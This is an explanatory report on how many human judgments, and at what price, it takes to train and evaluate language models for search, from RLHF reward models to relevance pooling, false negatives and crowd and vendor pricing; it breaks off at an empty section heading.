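# The cost and scalability limits of human feedback for aligning language models in information retrieval

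## What feedback a language model needs for search work

Information retrieval (IR) is the task of finding documents in a large collection, called the corpus, that meet a person's need for information. The person states that need in a query, usually a question or a few words. Web search is the most familiar example, but the same methods also find the passages a chatbot uses to answer a question. Language models now do part of this work for a very large number of people. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and that AI Mode, its conversational counterpart, has over a billion. By July, Google had combined the two into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

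Developers often use human preferences to train language models for search, so that the outputs suit the people who read them. The number of preferences a project needs depends on the model's task and on how the developers use the feedback.

### The search pipeline

Most systems search in two stages. First, a retriever goes through the whole corpus and returns a list of candidates, so it has to be fast. Some retrievers match words. BM25, the classic formula for this, scores a document by how often the query's terms occur in it, adjusted for the document's length. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers), and scores a document by the inner product of its vector with the query's. Many systems run both kinds and merge the two lists, as in the pipeline for biology papers in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*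 (2026).

The reranker then reorders the candidates with a slower and more accurate model. A common type, the cross-encoder, takes the query together with one document and outputs a relevance score. The computation required grows with the number of query-document pairs, so developers typically run it only on a short list, as *RAGSmith* (2025) explains. A reranker that took one millisecond per document would need more than an hour to score four million documents for a single query, but only a tenth of a second for a hundred candidates. However, if the retriever misses a relevant passage, the reranker never receives it, as *Bayesian Active Learning with Gaussian Processes Guided by LLM Relevance Scoring* (2026) points out.

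The survey *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shows that language models can do almost any job in this pipeline. Four of these jobs matter most for feedback.

A language model's most visible task in search is summarising results. It writes a short description of each one, and users decide from the descriptions which to open.

Language models also do the less visible job of writing synthetic queries. The model reads a document and writes a question that the document would answer. Developers use the resulting pairs to train a dense retriever when real labelled queries are scarce, or add the queries to the document to give word matching more terms to match. Both uses depend heavily on the quality of the queries. In *Unsupervised Large Language Model Alignment for Information Retrieval via Contrastive Feedback* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023),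 many of the queries a small model wrote were like "What is the main idea of this document?" Such a question fits every document in the corpus, so it doesn't help a retriever learn to tell them apart.

Developers can also prompt language models to rerank search results, either by scoring each candidate alone or by ordering the whole list. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that might inspire new research, tests rerankers, including one that ranks the top 20 candidates in a single call. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model in the comparison, produced the strongest results. Weaker models helped little, and on some queries their rankings were worse than the retriever's.

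The last job is answering from retrieved pages, or retrieval-augmented generation. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the retriever collects candidate passages, a reranker can refine their order, and the model writes its answer using the best ones.

### Training on preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a good answer. But people can pick the better of two summaries much more easily than they can write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that difference. The standard procedure, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a model that already follows instructions.

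Developers first have the model write several outputs for each prompt, and people say which they prefer. These outputs should be on-policy data, meaning they come from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Models write differently, so preferences between another model's outputs are a less reliable guide to this one's. Lambert calls the need for on-policy data an important assumption in the field but concedes that there is little public documentation for it. If the assumption holds, it directly affects cost, because preferences become less reliable as the model changes.

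The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. To speed up collection, each labeller ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons (K(K−1)/2 for K outputs). Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, so they are less useful for training than the same number from different prompts. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data.

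Next the developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a changed last layer, so that it takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the preferences. If outputs A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

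Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. It would predict the same for scores of 12 and 11, since only the difference matters. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first summary and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

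In the final step a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. The reward model is only a stand-in for the people, and it is least trustworthy on text unlike anything they judged. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and an output y, training raises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

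where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made some output ten times as probable as it was, the penalty on it is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty".

In this procedure, people supply preferences only to train the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Once trained, the reward model can score as many new outputs as the developers generate.

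Search developers have two other uses for human feedback, and neither needs a reward model. One is to train the retriever directly. This takes relevance judgments, which record how well a document answers a query, rather than preference judgments, which record which of two items is better for the same query or prompt. The retriever learns to score the relevant document above the others. It has to do this across the whole corpus, so the labels (or good substitutes for them) must cover the range of queries and documents it will handle. Dong and colleagues note that new web pages appear daily and that dense retrievers often fail on them, so developers keep needing new training pairs. However, a relevance judgment concerns a query and a document, not a model's output, so it stays valid when developers replace the retriever. This is an advantage over on-policy preferences.

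The other use is a test set, which can be far smaller because it only has to show which of two systems is better on average. With 200 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from a tie, but not a 52% one. Dong and colleagues tested their summaries on about this scale, using 200 groups of four similar documents and three doctoral students as annotators. Groups and prompts are different units, but comparing these 200 groups with InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts gives a fair idea of how much more feedback training a model takes than testing one.

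### Pointwise, pairwise and group-wise feedback

The amount of work also depends on how much a labeller must read before judging. In an invented example, three news stories report a fall in Philippine share prices and mention thin trading, but the first blames losses in New York, the second higher interest rates and the third a weak peso. A model summarises each of them as "Philippine stocks fall". A labeller who read only one of the stories would not see that its summary fails to distinguish it from the others. Dong and colleagues print real cases in which FLAN-T5, an openly available language model, gave three similar documents the same summary.

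In pointwise feedback, a labeller rates each item on its own. The labeller reads the first story and its summary, finds the summary true and short, and gives it four out of five. The other two summaries get the same mark for the same reason. All three ratings are fair, but they don't show that a person looking at the three results could not tell them apart.

In pairwise feedback, a labeller compares two items. For example, a labeller who has read only the first of three stories might have to choose between "Philippine stocks fall in thin trading" and "Philippine stocks fall after New York losses". The labeller could pick either. They would have to read the other two stories to know that all three mention thin trading and only the first mentions the New York losses.

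With group-wise feedback, the labeller judges each item in the context of the whole group. In this example, the labeller reads all three stories and checks whether each summary points to its own story and not to the others. Dong and colleagues argue that this distinctiveness matters more in search than elsewhere, because documents that answer the same query naturally resemble one another. It also matters for synthetic queries. If the model invents "Why did Philippine stocks fall?" for the first story, training treats the other two stories as wrong answers, even though they also answer the question well.

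Dong and colleagues describe RLHF as a pointwise method. This is true of the fitted reward model, which scores one output for one prompt without considering the neighbouring documents, but people in RLHF usually give pairwise feedback. Labellers can also compare two sets of summaries with the whole group in view. Three students did this in the paper's own test, choosing the better set for its distinctiveness, correctness and concision. Dong and colleagues grant that people could give this kind of feedback for training as well, but they object to the expense.

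Much search work does not require labellers to judge stories as a group. For the query "weak peso and Philippine shares", a labeller can grade each of the three stories for relevance without reading the other two, and a developer can train or test a reranker on those grades.

### Measures of ranking and agreement

Four measures recur in the evidence on search feedback, and two of them score a ranked list. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) scores each query by the position of the first relevant result in the top ten, then averages the scores over all queries. A query scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/4 if it comes fourth and 0 if the top ten contains no relevant result. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) uses graded relevance. It adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower-ranked ones, and divides the sum by the highest that any ordering could achieve,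 so a perfect ranking scores 1.

The other two measure agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how often two labellers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If guessing would have given 50%, kappa is about 0.45. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as human judges' and an automatic method's rankings of the same search systems. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five systems make ten pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is 0.8.

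### The claim that human feedback costs too much

Dong and colleagues write in their introduction that RLHF is flexible and generic, but that collecting human feedback at large scale is "expensive and usually prohibitive in IR scenarios". They later call human feedback on distinctiveness "clearly too expensive to scale". They use this claim to motivate their own method, which computes the reward from groups of similar documents instead of using human labellers.

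The paper claims that the cost of human feedback is usually prohibitive in retrieval, but it gives no price for a human judgment and no estimate of how many judgments the training would take. Its efficiency analysis compares only machine time, setting a language model that supplies the preferences (RLAIF) against its own method, which needs less computation. Lambert offers some support for the claim, reporting that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data because of its expense and complexity. But that observation is about language models in general, and showing that the cost is usually prohibitive in retrieval would require figures from retrieval.

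The term "IR scenarios" is also broad. It covers both a reward model for distinctive summaries, which may need group-wise judgments on new outputs every time the model changes, and a test set that three students can label. The claim is more plausible for the reward model. Whether it holds for a particular design depends on how many judgments the work requires and how much each one costs.

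## Counting the judgments

Grading is the simplest case to count. If labellers grade each document on its own, a query with K candidate documents takes K judgments. Collecting several opinions on each document multiplies that number. Multiple opinions are useful because one expert's grades are subjective and another's are "equally plausible", as *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) puts it. For that study, two more assessors regraded every topic in a standard test set.

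Comparing every document with every other takes many more judgments. Each of the K documents meets K − 1 others, and that counts every pair twice, so the total is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair of candidates takes 105 judgments for 15 candidates and 4,950 for 100. Researchers still use pairs because candidates of different quality can get the same grade. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) gives the example of the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", for which assessors gave 55 passages the top grade. The passages clearly differ when compared side by side. One lists nine kinds of food, while another is about broccolini and mentions iron among its nutrients. Comparing every pair of these 55 passages would take 1,485 judgments.

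Group-wise feedback takes even more comparisons. To check fully that each of G summaries fits its own document better than the others in the group, a labeller has to compare every summary with every document, which takes G² comparisons. Dong and colleagues use groups of 32 to compute their automatic reward, so a person doing the same job would make 1,024 comparisons per group.

| Documents | Grades | All pairs | Group-wise comparisons |
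|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 15 | 15 | 105 | 225 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 10,000 |

The last column probably overstates the human effort. People remember some of what they have read, and the three students in Dong and colleagues' test gave one overall verdict on each group of four. Judging a whole group at once gets harder as the group grows. At the paper's limit of 512 tokens per document, a group of 32 could contain about 12,000 words, and few people could remember that much while checking 32 summaries against it.

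### Whole corpora and pools

Even plain grading is impractical if K is the whole corpus. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz et al., 2023) reports that assessors for TREC-8, one of a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, spent more than 700 hours judging more than 86,000 documents, or about 29 seconds on each. MS MARCO, Microsoft's dataset built from Bing searches, has 8.8 million passages. At 29 seconds each, one person would need about 71,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work, to judge them all for a single query. Fifty queries would take almost 1,800 years.

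Passages are usually shorter than whole documents, so 29 seconds may be too high an estimate. But at five seconds each, judging them all for one query would still take six years. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that the second version of MS MARCO has around 138 million passages, which multiplies these figures by almost 16.

Pooling avoids most of this work. Evaluation organisers run many search systems on the same query, take the top results from each, merge the lists and remove duplicates. Assessors judge only this pool, on the assumption that a document no system ranked highly is unlikely to be relevant. TREC-8 pooled the results of 129 systems for 50 topics, which left about 1,700 documents per topic.

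If S systems each contribute their top d results, the pool holds at most S × d documents, and usually far fewer because good systems find the same ones. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) pooled only the first result from each of 16 systems, plus the passage that MS MARCO already labelled as relevant. Each query could have had up to 17 passages, but the average was 6.23.

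Judging every pair takes many comparisons even when the pools are small. For the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, Arabzadeh and colleagues counted 141,887 pairs. If every pool had been of average size, there would have been about 114,000, but the number of pairs grows quadratically with pool size, so large pools contribute disproportionately many. The researchers instead judged a random sample of 500 queries, with pools from 12 of the systems, which took 4,210 comparisons. Sampling lost little for ranking systems, since under the official labels the 500 queries put them in the same order as MS MARCO's full evaluation set.

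Pooling leaves every document outside the pool unjudged. If a later system finds relevant documents that no earlier system found, scoring with the old judgments usually treats them as irrelevant. The problem gets worse as the corpus grows, because a pool of fixed depth covers a smaller share of the relevant documents. The official overview of TREC 2021 concluded that the Deep Learning Track's collection, which used the 138 million passages, was probably not reusable because most topics had too many relevant passages.

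### Sorting and knockouts

Sorting needs fewer comparisons than judging all pairs because most of the results follow from earlier ones. Suppose a labeller has put 15 passages in order and needs to place a sixteenth. Comparing it with the eighth shows which half it belongs in, and three more comparisons fix its exact place. Building a ranking this way takes at most 45 comparisons for 15 passages and 573 for 100, while judging every pair takes 105 and 4,950. The number of comparisons needed to sort K passages grows roughly as K log K.

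A labeller who needs only the best passage can make even fewer comparisons. In a knockout tournament each comparison eliminates one passage, so finding the best of 100 takes 99 comparisons. The second best can only have lost to the winner, so the labeller can find it by replaying the winner's matches without the winner, which takes at most seven more comparisons. Repeating this for the next three places brings the total for the top five to about 127. Clarke and colleagues used a tournament with dedicated assessors to find the top five answers to each question.

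All these savings assume that preferences are transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A can be ranked above C without another judgment. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's preferences are generally transitive. But Arabzadeh and colleagues could not name a single best passage for 46 of their 500 queries, because three passages formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They had one judgment per pair, so error alone could have produced some of these cycles. If three passages are equally good and labellers choose at random, a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

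Random error is a serious problem even when a true order exists. If the better passage wins each comparison with probability 0.75, the best of 100 has only a 13 to 18% chance of winning a knockout tournament, because it has to win six or seven rounds in a row. Sorting is also vulnerable, since one early error puts a passage in the wrong half of the list and later comparisons can't move it back. If seven people vote on every match, the better passage wins the match 93% of the time and the best of 100 wins the tournament about 60% of the time, but the number of judgments rises from 99 to 693.

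Near-ties require many more repeated judgments. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.5 + Δ, it takes about 1/Δ² judgments for A's lead to reach two standard errors. That is 16 judgments if 75% of people prefer A, and 400 if 55% do. If the two are equally good, no number is enough, so a method that repeats each comparison until it has a clear winner may never finish. Such ties are common in search. For the query "Who is Jaffe?", a short biography of the actor Nicole Jaffe and one of the actor Taliesin Jaffe are both good answers.

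### Pruning a pool with noisy judges

That query comes from *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* by Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), who looked for a way to find the best passage in a pool with few human comparisons. In machine learning, "dueling bandits" is the problem of finding the best of several options through noisy pairwise comparisons. Yan and colleagues wanted a method that handles ties, doesn't ask too many different people about the same pair, and needs a number of comparisons that grows almost linearly with the size of the pool.

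They keep a probabilistic version of transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70%, A must beat C at least 70% of the time.

Most published algorithms failed their requirements on paper. The one they settled on came from Clarke and colleagues, and it works by pruning:

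1. Remove the passages that don't answer the query at all, using ordinary relevance grades.
2. If more than nine passages remain, pair each one at random with seven others, without repeating a pair. (If the number is odd, one passage gets an eighth opponent.) A person judges each pair.
3. Give each passage a score, the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. Drop every passage that scored half or less, and go back to step 2.
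5. Once nine or fewer remain, judge every pair among them and return the passage with the highest score, or several if they tie.

The score in step 3 estimates what the paper calls the Borda score, the average probability $q_{i,j}$ that passage i beats another passage j from the pool:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} q_{i,j}$$

Unlike the paper's text, its pseudocode keeps a passage that scores exactly half. This hardly matters, since no passage can win exactly half of seven comparisons.

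A round on K passages takes about 7K/2 comparisons and removes about half of the passages. With a starting pool of 100, the rounds take roughly 350, 175, 88 and 42 comparisons, and the last six passages make 15 pairs, for a total of 670. Each round takes about half as many comparisons as the one before, so pruning a starting pool of K passages can't take much more than 7K in all, and the final step adds at most 36. This is far fewer than comparing all pairs when the pool is large, but for a pool of 15 the reduction is small, from 105 comparisons to about 75 or 80.

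Yan and colleagues simulated the pruning algorithm 1,000 times on each of two artificial pools of 100 items. In the first pool, the items had a strict order, and the better one won each comparison with probability 0.75. The algorithm used 599 to 759 comparisons and returned the best item in 502 of the 1,000 runs. It returned a tie in almost half of the runs, so some of those 502 results also included other items. Three rival algorithms used 1,000 comparisons each and found the best item in only 108 to 141 runs. One of them, MergeDTS, needed at least 31 separate opinions on some pair in every run, while the pruning algorithm never needed more than five on any pair.

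The second pool had two equally good winners and 98 items that tied with one another. The algorithm returned at least one winner in 76% of runs.

In the first pool, the best item survives a pruning round if it wins at least four of its seven comparisons, which happens 93% of the time. Its chance of surviving all four rounds is about 75%, so roughly a quarter of the runs lost it during pruning, and another quarter lost it in the final step. The misses were often close, and the second-best item appeared among the results in 323 runs. Still, on this pool the algorithm did no better than the knockout with seven votes per match would with a similar number of judgments. Its advantages are that it needs fewer people to judge each pair and that losing a single comparison can't eliminate an item.

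Yan and colleagues then tried the algorithm with crowd workers on 50 queries from the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track. The track's assessors had already graded the pooled results of 63 system runs. For each query, the researchers built a smaller pool from all the passages graded "perfect", adding the next grade down only if the pool still held fewer than five passages. The pools ranged from 5 to 130 passages, with a median of 15 and a mean of 31.4. Judging every pair once would have taken at least 23,900 comparisons. The algorithm needed 9,713, about six per passage, in addition to the assessors' grades. Every ten useful comparisons came with three test comparisons to catch careless workers.

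The collection contained exact copies of some passages, which gave the researchers an unplanned test, since a copy of the winner should do about as well as the winner. Among the queries with enough passages to need pruning, ten had winners with copies in the pool, for a total of 12 copies. Nine of the 12 reached the top five, and the algorithm ranked the other three lower or pruned them.

The simulations had suggested that judging the final pairs a second time would reduce ties, so Yan and colleagues repeated the final round. This added 984 comparisons, for a total of 10,697 usable judgments. The two final rounds compared the same passages, but their results agreed poorly. Each round produced 75 best passages, counting ties, and only 25 were the same in both. The rounds shared a best passage on only 22 of the 50 queries. The 984 comparisons imply final pools of about seven passages per query,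 and picking winners from those pools at random would have given an overlap of about 16 passages.

This is weak evidence that the winner is the best passage. The weakness matters less when comparing search systems, because every finalist had already beaten most of its rivals. Yan and colleagues merged the two rounds and scored the systems by how high they ranked the winners. The resulting order had a Kendall's tau above 0.8 with an order computed from all the preferences, but some of that agreement arises because the two orders share much of their data.

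### One label for each of very many queries

MS MARCO's designers, by contrast, spread the labels over a huge number of queries instead of judging a few thoroughly. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that the training set has 502,900 queries and 532,800 labelled pairs of a query and a relevant passage, or about 1.1 labels per query. Most of the queries are questions that people typed into Bing. For each one, Bing retrieved the top documents, software extracted ten passages from them, and an assessor looked at all ten and marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The assessors therefore saw about five million passages to produce half a million labels.

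This design suits training, since a retriever has to handle many kinds of queries. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) reports that models trained on such labels also do better under thorough judgments by professional assessors. But the people who made the training labels were not told to mark every answer, or the best one, and they saw only part of the corpus, so many relevant passages have no label.

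*Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) gives an idea of how many relevant passages a narrow pool misses, using DuReader-retrieval, a Chinese dataset built in a similar way. For the training queries, annotators looked only at the top five results from Baidu and labelled an average of 2.57 passages per query as relevant. For the development queries, the pool also included results from more and stronger retrievers, and the average rose to 4.93.

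The missing labels cause trouble because a retriever also needs examples of irrelevant passages, and MS MARCO has none. Developers use unlabelled passages instead. They prefer hard negatives, which resemble the query closely enough to be difficult to tell from relevant passages, and typically take them from the top results of BM25 or of the retriever being trained. Unlabelled answers are most common in those results, so training treats some relevant passages as irrelevant. These passages are called false negatives.

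The usual training loss shows the damage. For a query q with a labelled passage $d_+$, and a set D that contains this passage and the negatives, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d_+)}}{\sum_{d \in D} e^{s(q,d)}}$$

where s is the retriever's score. Suppose an unlabelled passage answers the query just as well as the labelled one and gets the same score, while all the other passages score far lower. Each of the two then has half of the total, and training pushes the unlabelled answer down as hard as it pulls the labelled one up. A better retriever gives such passages higher scores, so it receives a stronger push in the wrong direction.

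Researchers have measured false negatives in several ways, so the percentages are not interchangeable. *RocketQA* (2020), which introduced a dense retriever, manually examined top-ranked passages that had no MS MARCO label and found that 70% were relevant or highly relevant. This figure applies only to passages near the top of a good ranking.

Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers which passage best answered the question. On 5,112 queries, a neural ranker had ranked a different passage above the labelled one, and workers preferred that passage 58.6% of the time. The workers did make mistakes, and when the labelled passage was ranked first, they preferred it to the second-ranked passage only about two-thirds of the time. But mistakes alone would not produce a majority against the label.

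In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched whole training sets for false negatives. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, checked up to 25 hard negatives for each query, and the stronger GPT-4o rechecked the queries it flagged. The table shows the share of training queries with at least one false negative, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Training set | Content | Training queries | With a false negative |
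|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Bing queries | 485,823 | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 | financial questions | 5,500 | 33% |
| NQ | Google queries | 58,568 | 33% |
| FEVER | claims to verify | 29,096 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | questions needing two or more passages | 84,516 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR | scientific papers | 12,655 | 3% |

In the paper's text, the share of MS MARCO queries with at least one false negative is 56%, but its counts (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%. Either figure makes the problem seem worse than it is, because one false negative among 25 passages is enough for a query to count. If false negatives occurred independently, a rate of just over 4% per passage would affect 67% of queries. Across all the datasets, 58% of affected queries had only one false negative.

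The measured rate of false negatives also depends on the model used to find them. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an open model to extract the part of each passage that answers the query, then rank these extracts against the one from the labelled passage. It relabelled hard negatives that ranked higher as positives, and removed those that ranked lower but still contained some answer. Out of every ten hard negatives, the largest model relabelled an average of 1.6 and removed 2.2, while the smallest relabelled 3.1 and removed 3.9. Human checks support the larger model somewhat more, but its kappa with people was only 0.37. GPT-4o's was 0.39 in Thakur and colleagues' test on 670 pairs. So false negatives are certainly common in MS MARCO, but nobody has a precise rate.

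Correcting the labels improves retrievers modestly. Thakur and colleagues trained the same small retriever on the original and the relabelled data, and its average nDCG@10 on 16 search tasks rose from 0.508 to 0.515. On the seven tasks least like the training data, it rose more, from 0.425 to 0.445. Choi and colleagues reached 0.521 on the 16 tasks by relabelling with their largest model. Poor relabelling can make retrievers worse, however, and the average fell to 0.501 when they used their smallest model.

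Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, used a model instead of human labels to choose the useful passages from a mixed set. It chose 2.9 per query on average, including about 85% of the passages that people had labelled. Yet a retriever trained on the half a million sparse human labels did better on MS MARCO's own test queries, with an MRR@10 of 0.386 against 0.353 for one trained on the model's choices.

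Sparse labels are harder to defend for testing. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection* (2021) found that treating more passages as relevant raises the systems' scores but leaves their ranking fairly stable. Arabzadeh and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced the official labels with the passages that crowd workers preferred. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.65, and much of the change was among the best systems. A hypothetical system that always put the officially labeled passage first would score an MRR@10 of 0.332 on the new labels, while the best real system scored 0.583. One label per query is probably enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but it can't reliably separate the best few.

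### Why training makes the count recur

The counts so far are for judging a set of passages once. Relevance labels can be reused when the retriever changes, but a better retriever brings up passages that nobody has judged. Arabzadeh and colleagues propose a way to keep a test set current. Whenever a system ranks an unjudged passage first, people compare it with the best passage known so far and keep the winner. That takes one comparison for each new passage, however large the original pool was.

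Retriever training also repeatedly needs new judgments when developers take hard negatives from the retriever's own results. As the retriever improves, its top results change and include new false negatives, which are relevant passages mislabeled as negatives. Earlier judgments are still valid, but they don't cover these passages.

A model that writes summaries or queries needs on-policy data, so people have to repeat the full set of judgments after each update, when the model writes different summaries of the same documents that no one has compared. In group-wise feedback, a change in one summary also affects the judgments of the others, because each has to stand out from the rest of the group.

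The number of judgments is largest when people score every output themselves. If a summariser wrote one summary for each of 31,000 documents (the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning), and people checked each summary against a group of 32, each pass would take 992,000 comparisons. At TREC-8's 29 seconds each, a pass would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work.

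The reward model in standard RLHF avoids this, and nothing in principle prevents a developer from building one that reads a whole group of documents. People would then have to judge new samples only when the summariser had drifted too far from the old ones. With R rounds of collection and N groups in each, the count is

$$R \times N \times G^2$$

With a thousand groups per round, groups of 32 require about a million comparisons and groups of four require 16,000. Dong and colleagues' objection to human feedback is therefore much stronger for large groups than for small ones. The number of rounds is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly a reward model becomes outdated.

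## Pricing human judgments

Yan and colleagues itemized the cost of human comparisons in their pruning experiment. They hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid $2.00 for a task of ten target pairs and three test pairs. Each test pair combined a known good answer with an off-topic passage, and workers had to get at least 75% of the test pairs right. The researchers paid those who failed but discarded their work. Amazon charged a further $0.40 per task.

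At $2.40 for ten target pairs, a judgment should cost 24 cents. But the experiment cost $3,830.41 and yielded 10,697 usable judgments, so the real price was just under 36 cents. The extra 12 cents went mostly on discarded work and on tasks that the researchers ran while debugging their interface. If each of the 13 pairs took an equal share of the worker's pay, the price breaks down like this:

| Part of the cost | Cents per usable judgment |
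|---|---|
| Pay for judging the pair itself | 15.4 |
| Pay for the test pairs | 4.6 |
| Platform fee | 4.0 |
| Discarded work and debugging | 11.8 |
| Total | 35.8 |

Only 43% of the money went to judging pairs that counted. A second experiment would need less debugging, but a developer who budgets for the pay alone could still spend about twice the budgeted amount.

The 36 cents also excludes the cost of the queries and passage grades, which TREC had already supplied. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, reports that grading for a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, or 480 to 960 hours at 40 hours a week. Training, supervision and software add further costs.

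Writing the queries can take longer than judging the documents. According to *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017), TREC spends four hours developing each topic it keeps. The paper also cites judging times of 15 seconds per document when assessors judge eight documents on a topic, and nine seconds when they judge 128 and have become familiar with it. Judging 128 documents at that speed takes 19 minutes, so developing the topic takes about twelve times as long as judging it. This favours judging many documents per topic when people have to invent the topics. A developer with a query log already has queries and can label only a few documents for each of many queries, as MS MARCO's designers did.

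### Prices for easier and harder tasks

Most of a judgment's price is somebody's time. A rough formula for the cost of one usable label is

$$c = \frac{w \, t \, v}{u}$$

where w is the hourly wage, t the time per judgment in hours, v the number of people who judge each item, and u the share of the spending that pays for usable judgments. TREC-8's 29 seconds per document would cost 12 cents at $15 an hour if nothing went to waste. With the u of 0.43 from the crowd experiment, it would cost 28 cents.

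Some labels are much cheaper than this. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a study of hate speech on TikTok in which people labelled 5,000 short comments for $416. But *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark about how AI papers build on one another, estimates that a person needs 3 to 10 minutes to work out a paper's relations to earlier ones. Even at an assumed wage of only $10 an hour, labelling the whole collection by hand would have cost $63,000 to $208,000, so the researchers used a model.

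Preferences for RLHF cost even more. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. Tasks that require scarce professionals cost the most. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes, at $100 an hour, to write each rubric for grading AI-generated medical notes.

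| Task | Source | Human price | Model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short comment | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Choose the better of two passages | Yan and colleagues | 36 cents | – |
| Find a paper's relations to earlier work | *LINEAGE* | 50 cents to $1.67 (estimate) | under 1 cent |
| Give a preference for RLHF | Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under 1 cent |
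| Write a clinical marking scheme | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | $29.50 | 2 cents |

These rows price different things, so they give only orders of magnitude. The price gap between human and model labels is also not always this wide. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), an industrial study from outside search, found that a commercial model's label cost 34 to 51% as much as a human one. Processing a video takes far more computation than processing a paragraph. Running a model on the company's own machines cut the cost to about 7% of a human label.

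### Buying preferences from a vendor

Few teams could recruit and train enough labellers for RLHF, so many buy preference data from specialised companies. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the buyer and the vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

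At $1 to $10 each, a $500,000 contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 preferences before any are discarded. Collecting one $10 preference on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost $330,000. A standard reward model is therefore affordable for a company that can pay for one small contract, but not for most university groups.

Scheduling causes as much trouble as price. Vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer who realises that the model isn't ready often can't postpone, and may have to keep collecting preferences on outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Data that the buyer can't use promptly goes stale. Little-known new customers can wait a long time for their data, and some vendors have delivered what they promised only after legal or financial threats. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preferences that never went into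 a final model.

### What search companies report

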